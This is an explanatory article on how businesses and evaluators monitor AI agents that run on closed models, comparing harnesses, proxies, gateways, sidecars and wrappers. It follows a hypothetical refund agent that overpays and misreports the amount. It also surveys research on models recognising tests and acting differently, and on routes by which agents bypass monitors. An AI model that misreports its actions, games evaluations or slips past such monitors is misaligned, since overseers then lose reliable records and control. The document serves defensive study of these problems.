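# Monitoring AI systems without their weights: evaluator-side and deployment-side designs compared

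## What an outside monitor is and where it can sit

Monitoring an AI system means recording or checking what it does while it runs, so that people can notice and respond to mistakes, misuse or unauthorised behaviour. Many of the people who do this cannot look inside the model. The companies that build the most capable models mostly sell access through an API, a programming interface that accepts and returns text, and keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on their own servers. A shop that builds a customer-service assistant on such a model has to monitor it from outside, as do a laboratory that tests the assistant and a regulator who investigates after something goes wrong.

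Many current assistants are *agents*, meaning that software passes the model's output to tools that send messages, change records or move money. Those tools mostly run outside the model provider's servers, so the shop can watch the actions closely even though it can't see the computation that produced them. How useful this is depends a good deal on where the monitor is placed.

### Levels of access

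Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, without seeing its weights or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to weights, activations and gradients, plus the freedom to train the model further. It defines grey-box access as a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which is separate from access to the model and covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

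Each level of access allows different techniques. According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor with only query access can run test sets, attack the model by hand and run automated searches that need only inputs and outputs. Access to token probabilities allows searches guided by those probabilities. Gradient-based attacks, the study of internal mechanisms and fine-tuning all need white-box access or something close to it. Casper and colleagues conclude that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) instead treats query access as the minimum an auditor should get, with more added where the question requires it.

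"Grey-box" has a second meaning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use it for a business that deploys another company's model and holds the logs, prompts and records of tool calls, but not the weights. They consider this the most common position in practice. By Casper and colleagues' definitions, the same business has only black-box access to the model, however detailed its logs are. From here on, the terms describe only access to the model, so this business has black-box access to the model and a full view of its own software.

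Writers also disagree about how to classify access to the reasoning text that many models now produce before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts a view of the reasoning under black-box access and log-probabilities (token probabilities on a logarithmic scale) under grey-box. The classification hardly matters to an ordinary customer, because commercial services provide little of either. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the API never returns the raw reasoning. Customers get a summary written by a different model, and on the newer models they get it only on request. On several of these, requests that try to get the reasoning into the answer may be refused. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens and provides a summary only to developers who ask for one.

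Probabilities are even less consistently available. In July 2025, Microsoft listed them among the features its service did not support for reasoning models. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that several GPT-5 models returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but that GPT-5.1 still returned some. It would be unwise to build a monitor that depends on a feature with such inconsistent support.

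### The path of one refund

A shop, for example, might run its customer-service agent on a closed model API and let the agent issue refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The shop's application adds the order record and the system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions, and passes everything to an agent framework, the software that runs the loop between the model and its tools. The framework sends the text and a description of the available tools through an intercepting proxy, a server that traffic must pass through so that the shop can record, change or block it. Such a server is called a *gateway* when many applications or agents share it. The proxy forwards the text to the model service on the provider's machines.

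The model cannot move money, so it requests a refund by returning a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a refund function, an order number and an amount. The framework reads the call and runs the function, which contacts the payment company. The framework then sends the result back to the model, which writes a reply to the customer. Beneath the framework, the operating system of the shop's server carries out every file write and network connection.

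Now suppose that the agent refunds $400 for the $40 kettle and tells the customer that $40 is on its way.

| Point on the path | What a monitor there can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's screen | The complaint and the reply ("$40") | The tool call and the payment |
| Application | The order record, the system prompt, the final reply | The steps in between, unless the framework reports them |
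| Agent framework | Each tool call with its arguments ($400), each result | The raw reasoning; side effects that the tool does not report |
| Gateway to the model | Prompts, replies and tool calls of all the agents that use it | Whether a tool really ran; traffic that takes another route |
| Model service | Everything the shop sends, the raw reasoning, the activations | The shop's databases and tools, except as the framework describes them |
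| Payment tool | A request for $400 and the credentials behind it | The conversation that led to it |
| Operating system | Processes, files and connections, including ones the framework never logged | Most of the meaning; encrypted traffic shows a destination and a size |

A monitor that reads only the conversation sees $40 in both the complaint and the reply, so it has nothing to flag. The payment tool receives an ordinary request for $400 and has no price to compare it with. A monitor at the framework or the gateway can easily compare the two amounts, since the order record and the tool call both pass through it. The provider could also make the comparison and read the model's reasoning, but it cannot check that the shop's order record is correct or that the payment went out.

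### Who runs it and where it sits

The table shows where a monitor can sit but not who runs it, and discussions of monitoring often merge the two. An *evaluator-side* monitor is run by whoever tests the system, either in a test environment or by querying the live service from outside. A *deployment-side* monitor is run by the model's provider or the organisation that uses the model, and it sits in the path of real use.

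The same monitoring code can serve both an evaluator and a deployer. For example, a wrapper, which is code that runs before and after a tool call, can compare an agent's refund with the price of the order. An evaluator connects the wrapper to a fake payment service, gives the agent a few thousand invented complaints and counts the overpayments. A shop puts the same wrapper in front of its real payment service and blocks any overpayments. The evaluator's results cover only the complaints it thought of, while the shop sees how the agent handles its actual customers.

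The software can also be a library loaded into the application's own process, or a sidecar, a separate process that runs beside one application and watches its traffic. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) designed a recorder that sits between an agent and its tools and can be a library, a sidecar, a proxy or middleware for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools). In each form, it attaches to every tool call a record of whose authority the agent was using.

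Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how much it matters who does the monitoring. A financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can line up its logs, prompts and tool calls and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs, so it must build a substitute model and probe that to infer the cause, and its conclusion is much less certain.

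Engineers usually use "proxy" to mean a server that traffic passes through, but in machine learning it can also mean a second model that stands in for one whose internals are out of reach (Dehghantanha and Homayoun say "surrogate"). From here on, "intercepting proxy" always means the server, and a *stand-in scorer* is a second model, usually with open weights, that scores the actions of a closed one.

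### Blocking an action and reviewing it later

A monitor that blocks actions must finish its check before the action takes effect. *Agenra* (2026) describes such a monitor. When the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor checks it before it runs, using rules that the application has installed. Mishra and Sharad's recorder lets investigators reconstruct afterwards what an agent did and under whose authority, but it does not prevent any action. In the kettle case, *Agenra*'s kind of monitor could save the shop $360 if it had a suitable rule, and the recorder would help the shop find out where the money went.

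Checking early has drawbacks. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where an instruction came from and what the user meant, but, as *Kairos* (2026) points out, a monitor can only estimate the instruction's origin and has no full statement of the user's intention. If it can only allow or block an action, it has to err towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through. It also decides before the action's outcome is known. In *Agenra*, for example, a permitted call counts against the agent's quota even if the tool then fails.

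*Kairos* takes a middle course and holds effects until the monitor has checked them. How it holds them depends on what they affect. The monitor can keep a refund entry in the shop's own database in a staging area and discard it if the check fails, and from outside it will look as if the agent never proposed it. A payment instruction goes to another party and can't be reversed once sent, so the monitor can only hold it back until the check is done. The agent can carry on meanwhile unless it needs the payment company's answer. The monitor must also tell the agent about a refusal, or the agent will go on as though the refund had gone through. *Kairos* argues that checking this late has less overhead than blocking each proposal when violations are rare, which is arguably the normal situation for an agent that mostly follows its user's intentions.

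Any monitor that can stop an action needs a rule for what happens when the monitor is unavailable. In a *fail-open* design, actions proceed, and in a *fail-closed* design, they stop. The shop should decide before an outage whether refunds will go through unchecked or stop until the monitor is back.

### The three conditions for a reference monitor

Computer security has an old standard for monitors that block. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how to protect shared computers against a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run programs of his own. (An agent with valid credentials and the ability to run code is in much the same position.) Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what the user may do. It has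 to meet three conditions:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The mechanism must resist tampering because one that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The check must also apply without exception, a condition now usually called *complete mediation*. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-resistant and small. The mechanism must be small because otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case. Trial attacks can't establish this either. Anderson remarks that when testers fail to break in, all one can say is that the security of the system is unknown.

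The study then applies the conditions to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, as a reference monitor would. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so some accesses escaped the check. The operating system itself didn't qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

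The refund wrapper can fail in the same ways. If the agent can also run shell commands and read the file that holds the payment key, it can move money without going through the wrapper. If the wrapper is a library inside the agent's own process, code that the agent runs there may be able to alter it. And if the wrapper asks another language model whether the refund looks reasonable, the check is no longer small enough to analyse exhaustively, because the model has billions of weights. Such a judge can still be useful, but its reliability has to be measured through error rates rather than proved. *Agenra* instead does its checking by default in a compiled core written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the core's functions carry proofs. Someone still has to protect both the monitor and the path that dispatches the calls from modification.

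Even a monitor that met all three conditions would enforce only the rules people gave it. *Agenra* acknowledges that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly, and that no monitor can enforce a rule missing from the policy. If the shop's only rule is a $500 limit per refund, a monitor that works correctly will still allow the $400 refund.

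### Five criteria for comparing designs

Few of the monitors that organisations can build around a closed model will fully meet Anderson's conditions, and those that only record are not designed to. Comparing them therefore requires looser questions, starting with what each monitor sees. The refund table lists this for each position.

Coverage is the share of relevant events or components that the monitor records or checks, and complete mediation means that it covers all of them. Coverage is hard to establish from a log alone, because the log does not list the events missing from it. When an agent bypasses Mishra and Sharad's recorder, the recorder gives no direct signal. At best, an investigator notices that the log shows no activity where the list of expected tools suggests there should be some. Their main simulation assumed that 80% of tool calls went through the recorder. The shop would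 need a second source, such as the payment company's statement, to know how many refunds are missing from its log.

The integrity of the records depends on who could have altered or invented them. Mishra and Sharad trust the fields that the recorder derives itself, such as timestamps, the tool's address and the authenticated user, and treat any label supplied by the agent as a hint. A note from the agent that reads "manager approved" is very weak evidence of approval.

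Monitors differ in timing: whether they block an action, hold it or review it later, and, more broadly, whether they work during testing or operation. Cen and Alur distinguish prospective audits, which take place before release or pose situations that have not yet arisen, from retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour. An evaluator can do either kind, while the shop's wrapper acts at the moment of the refund.

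A monitor is independent to the extent that whoever runs it is separate from the party it watches. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation under audit; external auditors, whom it hires; and third parties such as regulators and journalists, whom it neither employs nor pays. More independent monitors tend to see less of the system. In the financial firm example, the regulator has the least stake in the outcome but sees only harmful outputs, while the provider, which can examine the weights, would be investigating its own product.

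## Monitors run by evaluators

The regulator in the financial firm example sees so little because it arrives after the harm and controls nothing around the model. An evaluator who builds a test in advance may have the same black-box access to the model, but controls everything around it, including the invented customers, the fake payment service and the machine the agent works on.

### Test harnesses

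A test harness is a program that gives a model tasks, records what happens and scores the results. *Inspect* is an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An Inspect evaluation starts from a dataset of inputs, each with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. A *solver* turns each input into a result. The simplest solver calls the model once, while a more elaborate one runs an agent with tools. A *scorer* then compares the result with the target by matching text, using another model as a grader or applying a custom rule.

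For the refund agent, an evaluator might write 2,000 complaints and use the price of each order as the target. The solver runs the agent with a refund tool that writes to a fake ledger, and the scorer fails every sample in which the ledger shows a refund larger than the price. The scorer has to read the ledger and not just the agent's reply, because the reply in the kettle case looked correct.

An agent that runs commands also needs a *sandbox*, an isolated environment (usually a container or a virtual machine) that limits the damage it can do. According to *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in each command at the model's request. The harness therefore records every command and its output first-hand, but not everything a command sets off. If a command starts a program that takes many other actions, the log shows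 only the command and whatever the program printed. Printed output can also be cut off without any error, because the built-in sandboxes keep only the last part of a very long output (10 MB by default) and still report success, according to the Institute's *Sandboxing* page.

The evaluator holds the log, which Inspect writes by default to a folder where the evaluator runs the test. It contains the settings, each sample's input, output and score, and the number of tokens used. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* page, Inspect keeps the raw API request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for errors, unless the evaluator asks for all of them. For OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers, it also keeps the request's id, so the evaluator can ask the provider about a particular call. If someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the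 file keeps the original value along with the editor's name and reason. This helps with honest corrections but would hardly stop an evaluator who wanted to rewrite the file.

A pass rate alone can mislead, because an agent may pass for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. For example, if the fake payment service in a test is down, a refund agent can't overpay anyone and gets a perfect score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a growing practice of reading transcripts alongside the scores. A transcript contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

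### Intercepting an unmodified agent's model calls

Many agents come as finished programs with their own loop and their own tools, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. An evaluator who rewrote one to fit a harness would end up testing a different agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* documentation describes an alternative, which puts an intercepting proxy inside the sandbox:

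1. The evaluator installs the agent in the sandbox and changes one setting, the address to which it sends its model calls. The new address belongs to a proxy on the same machine.
2. The agent sends the conversation so far and its list of tools to that address, just as it would to the model's provider.
3. The proxy relays the request to Inspect, outside the sandbox. Inspect removes or changes some of the settings and forwards the request to the model under test, using a key that never enters the sandbox.
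4. The model replies, perhaps with a tool call. If the evaluator has set an approval policy, Inspect applies it before the agent receives the reply. When the policy rejects a call, Inspect tells the model why and asks for another reply, and the agent receives only the replacement.
5. The agent runs the tool itself, inside the sandbox, and reports the result in its next request.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, an add-on package, sets this up for Claude Code and Codex CLI.

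The last step is the weak one because Inspect records every model call that passes through the bridge but neither runs nor checks the tools that the agent runs for itself. The UK AI Security Institute calls the resulting transcript "the agent's own account of its tool use". In the kettle case, the log would reliably show that the model asked for a $400 refund, but it would have only the agent's report of what the refund tool then did. Approval has a similar gap because it covers the command and not its effects, so an evaluator who approves a script called refund.py allows whatever is in it to run.

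An evaluator who needs a reliable record can use an agent whose tools the harness runs, or supply the sensitive tools from outside the sandbox as *bridged tools*, which Inspect runs and records itself. With bridged tools, each call the model proposes permits only one execution, with exactly the proposed arguments, and Inspect rejects anything else. If the agent program tried to pay the same refund twice on one proposal, the second attempt would fail and appear in the log.

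This guarantee doesn't hold for every agent. With most current GPT models, Codex CLI has the model write a script that calls the tools, so Inspect has no individual proposals to match and rejects all the calls. The calls work only if the evaluator turns matching off, and approval then covers the script as a whole but not the individual calls it makes.

Some actions take place entirely outside the sandbox. When a model searches the web or runs code on its provider's servers, the request comes from those servers, so the sandbox's network rules do not apply. Approval does not cover these tools either. The bridge withholds them unless the evaluator grants them, but most Inspect SWE agents grant web search by default.

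The evaluator can vary the prompts, the tools, the approval policy and even the model behind the agent. But the bridge also makes changes the evaluator may not intend. By default, it drops the agent's own settings for temperature (how random the output is), reply length and reasoning effort, on the grounds that the agent's makers tuned them for another model. Claude Code makes some background calls to a smaller model, and the model under test answers these too unless the evaluator specifies otherwise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* that proxies of this kind can alter how an agent runs, making the recorded run unfaithful. The objection seems fair for the default settings. An evaluator who wants to test the product as sold should probably use Inspect's option to forward the agent's own values.

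### The network proxy at the sandbox boundary

The bridge handles model calls, and a separate network proxy handles other traffic that tries to leave the sandbox. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a sandbox that by default can reach only its own services and a name server. At the strict setting, the evaluator lists the permitted hosts, and on most types of sandbox the agent reaches them through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. For hosts on the plain list, this proxy passes only requests that fetch something, so an agent can download a software package or copy a code repository but cannot upload its changes. A program that ignores the proxy cannot reach any of the listed hosts. For this one kind of traffic, the design comes close to Anderson's complete mediation.

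The proxy's request log is less dependable than its blocking. The proxy logs each request's method, host, path and status code, along with the rule that allowed it. METR describes this log as best effort, meaning it can lose records while the blocking continues. The platform's operator holds the log, and Hawk's ordinary log command does not include it. If the evaluator allows access to the whole internet, some types of sandbox get no proxy and therefore no request log, and others record only the host, port and number of bytes.

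Even a full record of requests reveals little about why the agent made them. Suppose the refund agent may fetch pages from a supplier's website. If it requests the kettle's product page, the proxy records the same entry whether the agent is checking a price or has strayed from its task. The proxy also doesn't reliably stop data from leaving in requests to a permitted host. Docker, which makes widely used container software, similarly warns that the filter in its own sandboxes restricts the domains a process can reach but does not inspect the content. METR recommends combining the network limit, which controls where an agent can go, with human approval of tool calls to control what it does.

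Configuration mistakes are easy to make. Inspect's automatically generated Docker setup has no network access. A custom configuration replaces that setup completely, including the line that turns the network off, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that Docker's own default then gives the sandbox internet access. Turning the network off also restricts only processes inside the container, so custom tools and scorers that run outside it can still go online. Hawk doesn't automatically check the configuration before a sensitive test, and METR tells evaluators to read through the final settings themselves.

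### Querying a live service repeatedly

An outsider can also monitor a service without building any environment. The evaluator sends a fixed set of questions to the public API every week or month, scores the answers and compares them with earlier ones. This is worth doing because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan (2026) cites two examples in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

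A real change is hard to tell from noise because a model answers differently each time and the scorer makes mistakes. Kaplan asks how to interpret a rise in the rate of bad answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 independent answers each time, that would be a rise from 4 bad answers to 9. The gap is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large roughly one time in six.

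Kaplan's method begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its scatter shows how much apparent change noise alone can produce. The evaluator then puts the same questions to the model before and after a suspected change and compares the answers question by question, so that any constant bias in the scorer cancels out. Two of the question sets have 30 questions each, with every question worded six ways. Each of these sets therefore has 180 prompts but only 30 independent units, since a model tends to answer rewordings of one question alike. If the evaluator finds no change, they must state how large a change could have gone undetected. Kaplan reports reliable detection of shifts of a few percentage points in tests on two small open models altered on purpose, not on a commercial service.

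Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice with a growing share of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, the model's behaviour looked like that of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share grew. An outside evaluator who tests only the default setting could therefore miss a change that affects every customer who turns reasoning off to save money.

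The evaluator holds the whole record of questions, settings and answers. The record contains no real customer conversations and nothing that a customer's agent did with its tools. An outside evaluator can vary the prompts and any settings the API offers, but cannot switch off the provider's safeguards. If the answers change, the evaluator cannot tell from the comparison alone whether the provider altered the model, a filter or a hidden instruction. Statistical tests for model substitution use similar queries to check only whether the model was replaced.

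### The case for testing from outside

The most obvious advantage is independence, since the evaluator chooses the questions, keeps the log, and can query the system repeatedly with an ordinary account, without further consent from the provider. Cen and Alur add that evidence from queries can be definitively attributed to the system, whereas other kinds of access give less conclusive evidence about how it behaves. The same audit still works after the developer changes the training process. Cen and Alur admit that queries cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

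Evaluators can also repeat tests. Inspect gives each sample its own sandbox, so nothing left over from one run can affect the next, and the evaluator can give the same 2,000 complaints to next month's version of the agent. Exact repetition takes some care, because the publisher of the default container image can later reuse its name for a newer image. The UK AI Security Institute suggests pinning the image by its hash.

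Perhaps the best argument for monitors run by evaluators is that evaluators can create situations that would be rare and harmful in deployment. A shop might go a year before a customer sends it a forged note from the manager, and that note may cost the shop money. An evaluator can write 500 forged notes and test them all against a fake ledger. The UK AI Security Institute goes further and tests whether an agent can escape its sandbox. Some evaluators also test models with the safeguards removed, and the *Agent Bridge* page mentions a cyber evaluation of such a model as a case that needs extra containment. Removing the safeguards from a closed model requires the provider's cooperation, which makes the evaluator somewhat less independent.

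### When the tested system differs from the deployed one

All these advantages apply to the system being tested, which may differ from the one in use. Wang and colleagues ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in nine agent frameworks on 23 benchmarks. Average correctness ranged from about 0.42 in the worst framework to 0.77 in the best. They call this difference limited because the frameworks varied even more in planning and tool use. But 35 points is a large difference for a shop that wants to know whether a published score applies to its own refund agent. The bridge was designed partly to address this problem. It lets evaluators test the actual agent program, though with the altered settings described above.

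Containment also widens the gap between evaluation and deployment. Java programs and remote logins that ignore METR's proxy will fail inside the sandbox even if they work on the shop's server. An agent that runs into these failures may change its plan, and the evaluator then learns how it behaves on an unusually restricted machine.

The kind of task also matters. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made it look fine in chat tests, so an evaluator with only a chat harness would have passed it, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent.

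### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing whether a model recognises a test, whether it says so in its reasoning, and whether it acts on that recognition.

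Models' ability to tell evaluations from real use is fairly well established. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five questions chosen to suit that model, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live product. The transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Twelve models achieved AUROCs between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each closed family did best.

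Those numbers need some discounting because chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agent sessions. A model that called every chat a test would score about 0.60. The models were also asked whether each transcript was a test, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

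Evidence that models recognise tests unprompted comes mostly from reading their reasoning, and the results vary widely. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs that tested for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the test report published with the model), which says that stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of such statements in its own test environments. But a model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open-weight models and could separate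 test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. Outside evaluators can't run this check on a closed model because they don't have access to its activations.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites studies that link stated awareness with more refusals and inflated safety scores. That is only a correlation, but researchers have also directly altered models' internal representations of test awareness and found that the models then complied more or less often with harmful requests. Li and colleagues cite two Anthropic system cards, including the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, among reports of such effects. However, Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. Kaplan's own questions looked like test questions,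 and drift was no smaller on the most test-like ones.

So an evaluator can't assume that a good score is inflated, but can't rule it out either. According to a 2026 Anthropic document that Kaplan cites, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues point out that a score could also be too low, if a model behaves badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real.

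### Attempts at more realistic tests

To make tests look less like tests, Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed in 2025 to take a real conversation, remove the assistant's last reply and have another model write a new one. Li and colleagues examined how realistic the resulting data is. They had found that a transcript's realism score depended partly on which model had written it, and that all the models they tested rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike. Replacing the last reply did not remove this effect, nor did replacing the last nine messages. The model that wrote the original conversation accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in scores at every depth of replacement. This is a bias in the measurement, and it doesn't show that a model would recognise the rebuilt conversation as a test. But it does mean that a conversation taken from real use can still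 carry traces of a model other than the one being tested.

Realistic tasks only partly prevent a model from recognizing a test. SWE-bench consists of real software problems and GDPval of professional work. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from small versions or samples of such benchmarks, it almost never answered that the purpose was to measure performance. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it identified them as tests about nine times in ten. The tasks looked like real work, but other features of the transcripts revealed that they were tests.

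Researchers with access to a model's activations can also adjust them. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Evaluators with black-box access cannot do this, but they can publish a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results, as Li and colleagues recommend, so that readers know how far to trust a good score.

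The best material for a realistic test is a record of what customers ask and what their agents do. Li and colleagues collected their real conversations from public sources and concede that these are unlikely to match any provider's traffic. Providers and the businesses that use their models hold the records, so an independent evaluator usually has to ask for them.

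## Monitors built into the deployment

The provider and the shop collect those records with monitors that run while customers use the agent. These monitors have to run fast enough not to delay the business, and some can halt it when they break. The designs differ mainly in when they intercept a refund.

### Checks on the model service

A provider can check the shop's traffic when a request arrives, while the model writes its reply, or afterwards in stored logs. The provider has the model's raw reasoning and activations as well as the requests and replies. It can also compare the shop's traffic with that of its other customers, which might expose a fraud that would look like a single odd complaint to any one shop.

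The provider knows much less about the shop. It can't tell, for instance, whether the shop sometimes refunds more than the purchase price as a goodwill gesture. A general check for fraud or malicious code is unlikely to stop a $400 refund. The shop could write "never refund more than the price" into the system prompt, but that only instructs the model and doesn't check what it does.

A check that must finish before the reply goes out adds to the response time, while a review of stored logs does not. The shop can't measure this added delay because it observes only the total response time. The provider also decides whether the service responds to a broken check by returning an error, which the shop would notice, or by answering without the check, which the shop would probably never discover.

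Traffic can bypass these checks by accident. If the application switches to another company's model during an outage, the new provider may check for different things. A nightly script that reissues failed refunds makes no model call, so its actions never reach a provider.

### Gateways

A gateway in front of the model service receives the same requests and replies, but the shop runs it and sets its rules. It can record the time, the calling application, the model, the prompt, the reply and the number of tokens. Because all the shop's agents use it, it can detect that two of them have requested a refund for the same order. It receives the outcome of a refund only when the framework includes the tool's result in its next request to the model.

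A gateway can also sit between the agents and their tools. Mishra and Sharad propose this as one form of their recorder. Each record must contain the time, an event number, the user who granted the authority, a number for that grant, the agent, the tool and a standard verb such as *read*, *write*, *share* or *invoke*. Fixed rules derive the verb from the name of the tool's operation. Optional fields cover the outcome, the resource, its sensitivity and the recipient.

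For the kettle, the recorder would show that the refund agent called the payment tool for a particular order, on whose authority it did so, and that the call succeeded. Leaving out the content protects customers' data, but none of the standard fields holds an amount. Unless the shop adds the amount as a label or stores the content separately, the record won't show the mistake, because a $400 refund looks the same as a $40 one.

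Mishra and Sharad measured the delay in a small deployment that produced about 70,000 events. Attaching the authority and writing the record added 0.01 milliseconds to the median tool call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Each record grew from 341 to 588 bytes. They expect higher figures in production. They measured only processing time, so a gateway on a separate machine would also add a network trip. Even then, the delay should be small compared with the time a model takes to reply.

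If the gateway stops, all the agents that depend on it stop too, unless the company has given them a direct route to the provider as a fallback. In that case, they keep working unmonitored. A more ordinary gap appears when a developer tests a feature using the provider's own address and a personal key. If nobody changes these before the feature goes live, its calls bypass the gateway.

### Sidecars

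A sidecar intercepts traffic at the network boundary of a single application. It can use rules written for that application, and its failure affects only one agent. It should usually add less delay than a shared gateway because the traffic doesn't leave the machine to reach the monitor. But if two agents refund the same order, each sidecar records one normal refund, so neither detects the duplicate.

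The sidecar can record the $400 and the order number only if the application sends its requests to the sidecar unencrypted or trusts a certificate that lets the sidecar decrypt them. Otherwise, it records only the destination, the time and the number of bytes.

Mishra and Sharad consider sidecars hard to bypass, provided that network rules force the agent's traffic through them. Without those rules, a program that ignores the proxy setting connects directly to the payment company. A framework might also hand a long job to a background worker on another machine that has no sidecar.

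### Forced and best-effort routing

Under forced routing, the agent can reach the payment company only through the monitor. The shop's network lets the agent's process connect only to the sidecar, and lets the sidecar connect to the outside. Keeping the payment key in the sidecar also helps, because a copy of the key could otherwise work from another machine. Under best-effort routing, the application is supposed to use the monitor, but nothing stops calls that bypass it.

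The difference matters most when a record is missing. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent ever refunded a certain order, and the log contains no such refund. Before looking, the shop thought the two possibilities equally likely. If the monitor records 80% of refunds, the probability that the agent issued one anyway is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6.

If the monitor records every refund, the probability is zero. The 80% is a generous simplification because it assumes that the monitor misses refunds at random. In practice, a best-effort monitor is more likely to miss every refund from one unmonitored script and none from the main application. An empty log then gives the shop no evidence about whether that script issued a refund.

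Mishra and Sharad therefore treat a missing record as meaningful only under forced routing and within a declared scope (the tools and machines the rules cover). In a best-effort deployment, investigators must keep a separate account of which tools the monitor covers and treat the rest as unknown. The recorder also marks a call as "unbound" when it can't determine whose authority the agent was using, so investigators don't confuse missing authority with a missing record.

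Even with forced routing, an empty log is conclusive only if the monitor was running and its records survived. If the monitor fails open for an hour, the log for that hour will be empty whatever happened. A monitor that writes a short entry every minute, regardless of activity, at least lets the shop tell a quiet hour from an outage.

### Wrappers

A wrapper intercepts the refund inside the application when the framework calls the refund function. It receives the order number and the $400 as ordinary program values, and it can look up the $40 price using the application's database access. Of all the designs, this one probably makes it easiest to stop the overpayment. The programmer decides which fields to record, typically the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the time it took.

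The delay depends on the check. Comparing a $400 refund with a $40 price takes almost no time once the monitor has the price, but asking another language model whether the refund looks reasonable could add seconds.

A few lines of code often determine what happens when a monitor fails. If the price lookup raises an error and the wrapper lets that error stop the function, the refund stops too. If the wrapper instead logs the error and continues, the refund goes through unchecked. A programmer may well have written it that way to keep a logging problem from annoying customers, without thinking of it as a security decision.

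Mishra and Sharad describe wrappers as fast and easy to add, but say their coverage is usually best-effort because it depends on how each agent is built. Anyone who adds a new tool, such as one that issues store credit, has to remember to wrap it. A subprocess (a separate program that the agent's program starts) can also bypass the wrapper.

### Libraries inside the application

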